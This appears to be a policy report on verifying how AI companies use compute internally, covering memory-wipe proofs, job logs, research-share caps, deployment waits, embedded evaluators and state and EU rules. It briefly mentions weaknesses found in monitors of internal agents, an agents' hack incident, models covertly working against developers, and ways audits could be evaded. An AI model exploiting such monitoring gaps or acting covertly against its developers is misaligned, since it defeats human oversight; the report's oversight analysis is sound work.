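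The inspectors need proof that the company erased everything. They send the servers a starting number, from which the servers calculate enough new numbers to fill all their memory. The inspectors then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each reply. That is enough time to look up a number but not to recalculate it, so correct answers show that the memory held only those numbers. All the memory has to be full at once, or the company could move its data from one part to another during the test.

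*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes early tests of memory wiping by Amodo's engineers. They erased nearly all the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, along with an attached disk, and then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips. From these speeds they estimate that wiping a unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Wiping the disks could take much longer. Filling a one-terabyte drive took an hour and 35 minutes, because it slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first 12 gigabytes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could therefore take more than a day.

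A weekly wipe would take up 0.4 per cent of a company's computing time if it lasted 43 minutes, and 14 per cent if it lasted 24 hours. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects verification to be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Writing to several disks at once or keeping storage outside the servers might shorten the wipe. Amodo expects that up to a gigabyte of each system will be impossible to erase, which is far too little to hold a large model but enough for some adapters.

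How much wipes hinder training depends on how often they happen. Weekly wipes would seriously hinder months of pre-training, but fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 25 minutes on 100 chips and would easily finish between wipes. The company would still have to find a way to preserve the result through the next wipe.

### Undeclared chips

The methods so far apply to servers that inspectors know about. To find the others, Parshall proposes looking for their power use on the electricity grid. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, as much as 20 American households. It also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. In a sample of buildings that used at least twice as much power as such a group, fewer than 1 per cent had a load as steady. Utilities already look for smaller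 loads. Sacramento's utility once reported to the police customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. After British Columbia's utility compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with what the meters recorded, it cut electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by over 80 per cent.

Chips on the premises of a much larger electricity user wouldn't stand out in this way. Inspectors would have to visit likely sites. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace-safety agency makes now. He leaves out sites that generate their own power.

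Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful. They think even a 10-megawatt facility has no power signature that would identify it as an AI site from outside, and that monitoring the grid depends on utilities cooperating. The disagreement is partly about who does the monitoring. Parshall assumes that the authorities can use detailed data from across the country's grid, which is realistic for a government enforcing an agreement at home. A rival government would have to trust the host's data or install its own meters, and it would have the most reason to worry about a secret project that the host supported.

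### Use without training

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would not know what the approved models were working on. If the imagined company's research agents train small models on servers declared for inference, a good monitor will probably detect it. But the rest of the agents' work requires only forward passes, so an agent designing the company's next model could produce the same power trace as one helping a customer with a spreadsheet.

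## How could the purposes of internal use be monitored?

Those two agents would look quite different in the company's own records. Each received instructions through an account, and the one designing the next model has probably started experiments. Inspectors could require the company to keep these records and let an outsider check them. But the company writes the records itself, and they contain much of what it most wants to keep secret.

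*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes that each AI company log all its computing, sort it into capabilities research and other work, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the figures. If companies then promised to move chips out of capabilities research, or governments ordered them to, outsiders would have some way of knowing whether they had done it.

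### Logging every job

The company would enter every job that runs on its chips in a database, with the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours it took. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it used | Onward links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs and agents the job started |
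| Internal inference | Account key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Research jobs the model launched, and whether its output feeds into training |
| Serving customers | Account key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The jobs it watches |

The links matter most for automated research. An agent may need only a fraction of a chip to run, but it can start experiments that occupy hundreds of chips. The links let an auditor trace a large experiment back to the agent that launched it, and from there to the account that gave the agent its task.

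Some business customers require the company to keep none of their text, so there would be no transcripts of their use. The log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and the GPU-hours, but not the subject. A company could hide research by running it through a cooperative customer with such a contract.

### Sorting research from everything else

The company next converts its chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and estimates how much of its computing power was idle. Then it classifies the jobs, using both AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these.

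They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as the company can't make large capability gains from permitted work. This rule seems sensible, because a company can't get a doubtful job permitted just by finding a safety purpose for it. It would disadvantage safety researchers, though, because their work often has some commercial benefit and would then have to compete for chips within the capabilities allowance.

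In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed avoiding this classification by having companies publish their safety research. It expected most research to mix safety and capabilities, and a regulator to know much less about the mixture than the company does. Companies would at first have to use about 5 per cent of their computation for published research, a share small enough that little would be lost if they used it all on capabilities. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold details such as code that reveals a model's architecture. If this produced useful safety work, the share would rise to 25 per cent.

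The group acknowledges that a company required to publish its experiments won't want to run them on its best production code, so the safety research may study systems that nobody uses. As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors read the research privately and estimate how much the company would gain by putting the findings into its leading models. That again requires somebody to judge what the research is for.

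### One agent, two repairs

Suppose an engineer at the imagined company asks a coding agent to find out why the customer app crashes on long documents. The agent traces the crash to a routine that splits text into pieces, and fixes it. It then notices that the company's training code uses a copy of the same routine, so it fixes the copy too, makes it faster, and starts a small training job on eight chips to test the change. The agent works for six hours, and the test takes 12 hours.

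The log would establish most of the facts. The entry for the agent gives the engineer's account, the model, and about 2.5 million tokens, which took roughly 1.4 GPU-hours if the chips ran at 10 per cent of their peak speed. The entry for the test lists 96 GPU-hours, the training code and the dataset. The two entries link to each other. An auditor who read only the engineer's request would have concluded that all of this work was for customer support.

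Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the test counts as capabilities research, and so does the agent's session, because part of the session improved the training code. Splitting the session in two would make almost no difference to the total, since the test used about 70 times as much computation as the session.

Now suppose the agent repaired only the app, and a week later a colleague copied the faster routine into the training code by hand. The links record which job started which, but not where an idea came from, so the session would stay in the other category, and probably nobody would think to move it.

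GPU-hours also don't measure how useful a repair was. If the faster routine sped up all the company's research jobs by 5 per cent, and those jobs occupied 500 chips, the company would gain the equivalent of 25 more chips, or 600 GPU-hours a day, from a session that used 1.4 GPU-hours. The log measures how much computation went into research, but a company whose agents have better ideas will make more progress with the same amount.

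### Publishing the shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical company, before and after it shifts its computing power. The last two columns show their shares applied to the 2,600 chips of this report's hypothetical company.

| Use | Before | After | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 1,664 | 494 |
| Customer work that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% | 52 | 26 |
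| Other customer work | 19% | 51% | 494 | 1,326 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 104 | 286 |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% | 104 | 286 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 182 | 182 |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent, or from 1,716 chips to 520. The group's August option would have cut it much further, to 5 per cent.

The effect on research depends on how much experiments matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

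software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If the company cut its research computation to 520 chips and its researchers worked as before, progress would slow to about 58 per cent of its former speed. But automated researchers run on the same chips, and if the company also had to cut their labour in the same proportion, progress would slow to 30 per cent.

Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If he is right, the share of chips that goes to research would be useful for auditors to monitor, because it drives progress and they can measure it.

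Larsen and Dean (2026), who posted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the AI Futures Project's blog, roughly estimate there that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

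Each disclosure would also explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computation they used. If a tenth of the computation under those labels had really gone to capabilities research, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabelled. If only a fiftieth had, the chance would be 45 per cent in any one report. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

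### Auditing a company that wants to cheat

A company with nothing at stake might report its shares fairly honestly. Once the shares limit its research, it has a reason to cheat. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their plan would then be too unreliable to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried hard to cheat.

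A scheme with this accuracy suits moderate caps better than severe ones. If the error is 6 per cent of the company's total computing power, a reported share of 20 per cent could actually be 26 per cent. The imagined company would then have 156 more chips for research than it had declared, an increase of 30 per cent. This would weaken the policy without defeating it. Under the 5 per cent cap, which allows 130 chips, the same error would more than double the research computation. The 6 per cent figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate.

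Dean and Larsen particularly worry about two forms of evasion because neither requires anyone to tell an outright lie. A company could get research done on chips outside its accounts, or its staff could put capabilities work in the wrong category, which they may do sincerely when their project depends on it. Dean and Larsen would make the company state explicitly that it does neither, in a document that carries penalties for misreporting. At first this would be the safety framework that California requires, and later a financial disclosure or something equally serious. They expect that chief executives and boards, not wanting to sign something false, would then check their own staff's figures.

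A reviewer also has to read the transcripts. With 520 research chips, the imagined company could run about 420 automated researchers, with one chip each for experiments and about 100 chips to run the agents. An AI reviewer of the same size would need up to 100 more chips to read everything the agents read and wrote. That is 4 per cent of the cluster, which is feasible, and reading only a sample would take far fewer chips.

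Reliability is the harder problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of OpenAI agents, known as the Hugging Face incident after the AI company involved. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments, so METR had to use AI to read them. It spent roughly $400,000 on this, asked OpenAI to raise its usage limit to 400 million tokens a minute, and still had doubts about whether the AI had described the agents' behaviour correctly. An auditor checking routine logs every two weeks would first have to notice that something was wrong, whereas METR already knew this and was looking for an explanation.

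### A wait before a new model may do research

A rule could limit which models do a company's research instead of how much research the company does. Dean and Larsen treat this as another use for the same records. An auditor would search the log for research jobs that ran on, or were started by, a model too new to be allowed. Lifland points out that the auditor would still have to account for every chip.

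*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), the LessWrong usernames of Lifland and Dean, distinguishes two limits on the models a company may use for AI research. Under a lag, the company may use only models that are at least a certain age, or newer models that are no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a fixed level of capability. Lifland and Dean think caps on computation are about as good as either limit, or slightly better. They would ideally combine a cap with a lag, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block internal deployment than reallocate computation.

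The modelling behind the AI Futures Project's August proposals showed a similar pattern. Compared with minimum shares for customers and safety, a nine-month lag allowed faster progress while models were weaker and slower progress once they were stronger. The group also likes that a lag has little effect if AI doesn't speed up research much. People who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion might therefore accept it.

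A much shorter wait would be easier to introduce. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company file a hash of each new version of a model with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents or on very long tasks. The company could keep training the version during the wait. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

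An inspector can check this rule by comparing dates. If the hash reached the auditor on 1 March and the log shows staff using the model on the billing software on 5 March, the company has broken the rule, whatever the purpose. Only the exception for safety testing requires anyone to judge why staff used the model. One case to watch for would be an agent that has the new version speed up the training code and labels this as testing. If models' efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, a 10-day wait would reduce it by about 7 per cent and a 90-day wait by half.

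A long wait might also reverse the usual order, in which the developer's staff get a model before the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos on 24 February 2026 and that the public still had no access four months later. The post argues that the most dangerous moment may come when a company hands its research to a new model, because a model with bad aims could pass them on to its successors. Delaying only the public release doesn't address that risk, and it makes it harder for outsiders to see what AI can do. The post favours releasing a model that can automate AI research before the company uses it for that purpose. The main drawback, which the post concedes, is that competitors could then use the model for their own research or copy its abilities by distillation.

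### What chip-hours leave out

Two companies could publish identical shares even if one lets agents rewrite its training code unsupervised for days and the other has an engineer read every change. Charnock and colleagues list disclosures about models in internal use that would show the difference.

| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to the public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work |
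| Usage | The kinds of task; whether agents run without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging and human approval; how the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, such as access to chips or changing the model's own weights; who may use the model; how staff report incidents; how often the developer reviews its rules |

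The usage row would be the most informative for the agent that made two repairs. Unlike the GPU-hours, it would show whether a person normally looks at such a change before it enters the training code. A fall from 90 to 10 per cent in the share of changes that a person looks at first would be an early sign that the developer was automating its research, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

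The answers are reliable only if the developer reports accurately on itself, so the list works best alongside a log that someone can check. An auditor could use the log to check several of the items, for example by measuring how long agents ran between human messages, or by looking for a job on the research cluster that came from a model without permission to use it. Safeguards also need testing by someone trying to break them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

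### People who know what the work is for

The engineer in the earlier example knows why the training code changed, and a few colleagues may know too. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the penalties for cheating were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its computation. It would still prefer auditors inside the company with as much access as a trusted employee.

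Interviews should work best when they start from the log. An auditor could pick a large job at random, ask its owner what it was for, and put the same question to someone else on the project. Several people would find it hard to keep an invented purpose consistent, particularly if the auditor already has the code and the transcript. Staff could also report anything missing from the log, such as a rented cluster at another firm.

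This protection weakens as research becomes more automated. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 87 per cent. If agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another, but a company needs far fewer people to run 40 secret experiments with agents than by hand. Regulators would do well to set up interviews before automation reduces the number of people they can interview.

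### What the evidence gives away

A complete log contains the company's code, its datasets, its failed experiments and the instructions it gives its agents. A competitor could save years by reading it. Even the published shares could help a competitor. If a company's research share jumped from 20 to 35 per cent in a fortnight, competitors might guess that it had begun a major training run. Charnock and colleagues note this danger and add that a visible shift of computation towards internal use could provoke competitors into speeding up their own research. They suggest publishing only summaries or normalised figures, and giving the details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

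The stakes are higher when governments monitor each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the national-security publication War on the Rocks, starts from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were needed, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The Soviet Union offered three a year, the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

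Daley argues that AI makes this old problem self-reinforcing. A state that fears what inspectors might learn provides less data, which leaves the other state less certain that the first is complying. Better analysis can restore some certainty, but it also lets inspectors infer more from the same data, including data they stored years earlier. For example, a series of totals alone might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state therefore becomes more cautious, while politicians in the other state point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

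His example is a limit on large training runs, but the argument seems even stronger for monitoring the purposes of internal use. An inspector can count chips without learning what they are computing, whereas judging what research is for requires learning something about it.

The main reply, given in Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), is that a computer can examine secrets without passing them on. The company and the verifier both inspect a program, the company runs it on its private data, and the verifier receives only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Unlike a human inspector, the program need not retain anything it examines. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each party kept its own data from the others. This matters because the verifier may have secrets too. A company that knew exactly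 how a classifier recognised AI research could word its instructions to avoid detection.

For the imagined company, the program would be a classifier that reads the fortnight's transcripts inside a sealed system and releases one number, the share of computation used for capabilities research. That number reveals very little. But the method can't correct for jobs missing from the log, and if the classifier can't confidently classify a job, such as the agent's two repairs, someone has to read the transcript or accept the uncertainty. An agreement could limit how much is revealed by allowing reviewers to open only a fixed number of disputed cases each year and counting the rest as capabilities research.

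Daley doesn't reject such methods, but he wants designers to show that they can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side confirm what inspectors collected and kept. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that the same could be done for a whole monitoring regime against a hostile state. Harack partly agrees. He thinks the sealed-off parts of today's chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

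### From companies to rival states

Much of Dean and Larsen's plan depends on the company and the auditor being subject to the same law. The company's own software writes the log, penalties deter its executives from lying, and staff can report violations to a regulator that will protect them. These safeguards would not reassure the US or Chinese government about the other country's companies, because a government that wanted to cheat could order a company to falsify its log and punish anyone who reported it. Neither government would let the other's auditors work inside its leading laboratories with an employee's access.

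Inaccuracy is also a bigger problem at national scale. In a country with five million frontier AI chips, a 6 per cent error would amount to 300,000 chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues on similar grounds that totals, such as the fraction of computation spent on training, are not enough between hostile states. Inspectors would need unforgeable evidence about individual jobs.

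The network taps and recomputation in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* could supply some of the evidence, and a classifier in the isolated cluster could then sort the requests by purpose. Such a system could use Dean and Larsen's categories and links almost unchanged. The two governments would no longer have to trust the company's log, but they would still have to agree on a classifier and on what to do about its mistakes. Military and intelligence work would be especially difficult to monitor, since a state may refuse to let any foreign program read it.

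In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that the rules must cover even secret government work. One of their designs needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a neutral facility, overseen by both sides, where checks can run on private data. Five years is a long time if the AI Futures Project is right that companies may have superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

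Daley recommends joint testing before governments settle their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national trials of what each monitoring system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Auditing one willing company under Dean and Larsen's plan could serve as such a trial. The auditors could ask some staff to hide research in the log, then measure how much of it they find.

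## What do laws and company commitments now require of models in internal use?

California, New York and the European Union all ask the largest AI developers about internal use. They mostly ask for each company's own account of the risks, and none asks for a log of jobs like Dean and Larsen's. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily gone further by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

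### California's summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The state is still working out how to apply it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

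This law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. A developer therefore does not have to publish a report for a model that only its own staff use.

Other duties do cover internal use. The company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

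Such a summary might tell an inspector very little about automated research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This definition doesn't cover faster AI research, so a company with 2,000 agents working on its next model could truthfully report that the agents were well contained without saying how many there were.

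Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state also has no independent way to check what a company tells it and receives none of the underlying test data. The framework has to cover how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

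The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation over a materially false statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Still, a company that wrote a limit on internal research into its framework would be legally bound by it. This is partly why Dean and Larsen wanted their disclosures in the framework. If the company later dropped the limit, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

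The law also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who runs research agents would probably have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

An earlier draft of the law included annual third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. They would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the legislature passed another bill, SB 813, in August 2026, which would give the state until January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models.

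### Models below the threshold

The imagined company wouldn't have to do any of this. Its pre-training and reinforcement learning together took about 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations, an eleventh of California's threshold, and it could repeat the reinforcement learning about 700 times before crossing that threshold. Seven repeats would be enough to cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, if regulators count post-training.

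Real companies may be in a similar position. If McCandlish's figures are right, California doesn't count most of the Claude models released in 2026 as frontier models, although Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of a larger model. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies and models they cover.

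### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. Both laws require regular summaries, leave "extensively" undefined and lack verification. The RAISE Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Regulators would then know which companies to ask, but not which models each company was using.

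Illinois goes further towards an outside check. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance independently, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor would presumably compare the company's conduct with the company's own written framework, so a vague framework would make the audit easier to pass.

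### The European code of practice

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against, and leaves the question open. Kwon and Casper lean towards thinking that the Act does cover such a model, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and they don't think the exemption for scientific research should extend to work on a commercial model.

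The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, applies only to companies that sign it. It comes closer than the American laws to requiring the information a verifier wants. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must describe to the European AI Office how they use a model and expect to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). A company that sold a coding assistant and also had it design its successor would have to report this.

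The description goes into a Model Report, which a company must provide only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper conclude, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety processes. After release, the company must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially. The code's examples include access to more tools and increased inference computation, so the requirement could cover a new research scaffold as well as new weights. But the company judges what is material, and Kwon and Casper worry that a model could change a great deal through daily fine-tuning without any single step seeming large enough to report.

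### Access before release

The US federal government has focused on model releases. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials who can examine the model have better evidence than a state office with a summary. But a review tied to release gives them no obvious occasion to examine a model that stays inside the company, or one that the company alters after launch.

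| Document or access | What triggers it | Who sees it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency report | Release to a third party | The public | None required |
| California's internal-use summary | The calendar, usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York's internal-use summary | The calendar, usually every three months | A state office | None |
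| EU Model Report | Release, then material changes | European AI Office | Independent evaluators test the model |
| Access under the executive order | A planned release | Federal government | The government can examine the model |

Starting internal use does not by itself trigger any of these rules. California and New York come closest, because the frameworks they require must cover a review before "extensive" internal use, but the company carries out that review itself.

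### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for pacing the development of frontier AI, starting by placing outside evaluators in their companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support.

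The evaluators are supposed to have "employee-like" access. Charnock and colleagues take this to mean roughly the access that the company gives its own staff who assess the same risks, or its senior alignment researchers. This includes access to internal systems, documents and people, usually on site. A company could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to explain to the evaluators.

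One argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators working inside a company can also see what the models are allowed to do there and who is watching them.

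| Assessment | People | Time on site | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | A small team | 6 days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face hack |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | The system that monitors internal agents |
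| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | Risks, with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Models' alignment in training, testing and internal use |

The investigators of the Hugging Face hack couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. On 28 July, METR published an outline of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a much broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments.

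Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings. Its examples of what it can't share publicly include information about computation and training, the figures that would show how much of its capacity goes into research. Charnock and colleagues would allow redactions only on narrow grounds and have the evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They want continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter, with serious unresolved concerns going to the board and eventually to a government body.

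AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that for evaluators to be independent, the company shouldn't own or govern the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Money could still be a problem under these conditions. For example, OpenAI gave METR the free computing credits that METR used to investigate OpenAI's own agents. An evaluator that relies on the company's help to read the evidence is in a weak position, even if the company never takes advantage of it.

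Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish the results. The principles concern models that covertly work against their developers. In the OpenAI project, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. These questions don't cover how much of OpenAI's research the model does, so a well-behaved model that did all of it would pass.

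The team might still learn of such a model during its work, and METR has already studied automated research at Anthropic. Apollo Research has also proposed third-party assessments of post-training, which could examine a model's intermediate versions, rollouts, reward signals and fine-tuning data. This would give a verifier much of what a pre-training certificate leaves out. But the proposal covers the training that leads up to a release, so it might not cover a version that the company never meant to release.

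OpenAI has already narrowed its promise somewhat. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo's announcement describes "scoped rules of access", which seems to support him. OpenAI did agree that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell what Apollo didn't see.

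### Outside auditors by the end of December

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

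| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

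The commitments are voluntary. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The timetable also doesn't specify whether the auditor will see internal models, so whether the accord is useful for monitoring them will depend on the contracts.

### One fine-tuned copy

Suppose a company large enough for all these rules to apply releases a model on 1 March 2027. In April it fine-tunes a copy on records of its own experiments, and on 15 April it gives the copy to its research agents. Customers continue to use the original. The company has signed the EU code and sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter.

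| Rule or commitment | What it would reveal | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's transparency report | Only the original model, because no third party gets the copy | 1 March |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | The copy, if the company assessed its risks and the summary mentions it | 30 June |
| EU Model Report | Any plan to use the model in developing others | 1 March |
| Update to the EU report | The new abilities or tools, if the company considers the change material | After the company decides this |
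| Federal access before release | Only the original model | February |
| Evaluators with access to internal deployment | The copy and what it is doing | Possibly within days |
| Auditor under the accord | Depends on the contract | No date set |

The EU report could give the earliest warning, since it has to cover expected use. It would help only if the company already planned the research in March. Even then, a sentence about using the model to develop other models would probably be true of every leading developer.

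The first scheduled notice after the change comes on 30 June, 76 days after the agents started work, which is far too late for a conversion that takes two weeks or less. A company could retire the copy before the quarter ended. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, a period that could easily fall between two summaries. They recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which is more than the laws require.

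Evaluators on site have the best chance of noticing in time, if someone shows them the copy or they can search the company's systems themselves. Their options after that are less certain. If they had to wait for a quarterly report, the public might not hear before the state of California does. A fast private channel to the company's board would help if the staff had broken the company's rules, but not if the board had approved the work.

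### What a rival state could learn

The Chinese government can read the safety frameworks, the transparency reports and anything the evaluators publish. From January 2027 it can also read California's anonymised annual report on safety incidents. It would learn which models American companies have announced, how the companies say they manage those models, and where METR has found weaknesses in the monitoring. It couldn't read the confidential summaries or the EU Model Reports. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of what they publish for five years, so an American regulator might one day see the redacted information, but a foreign government has no right to see it.

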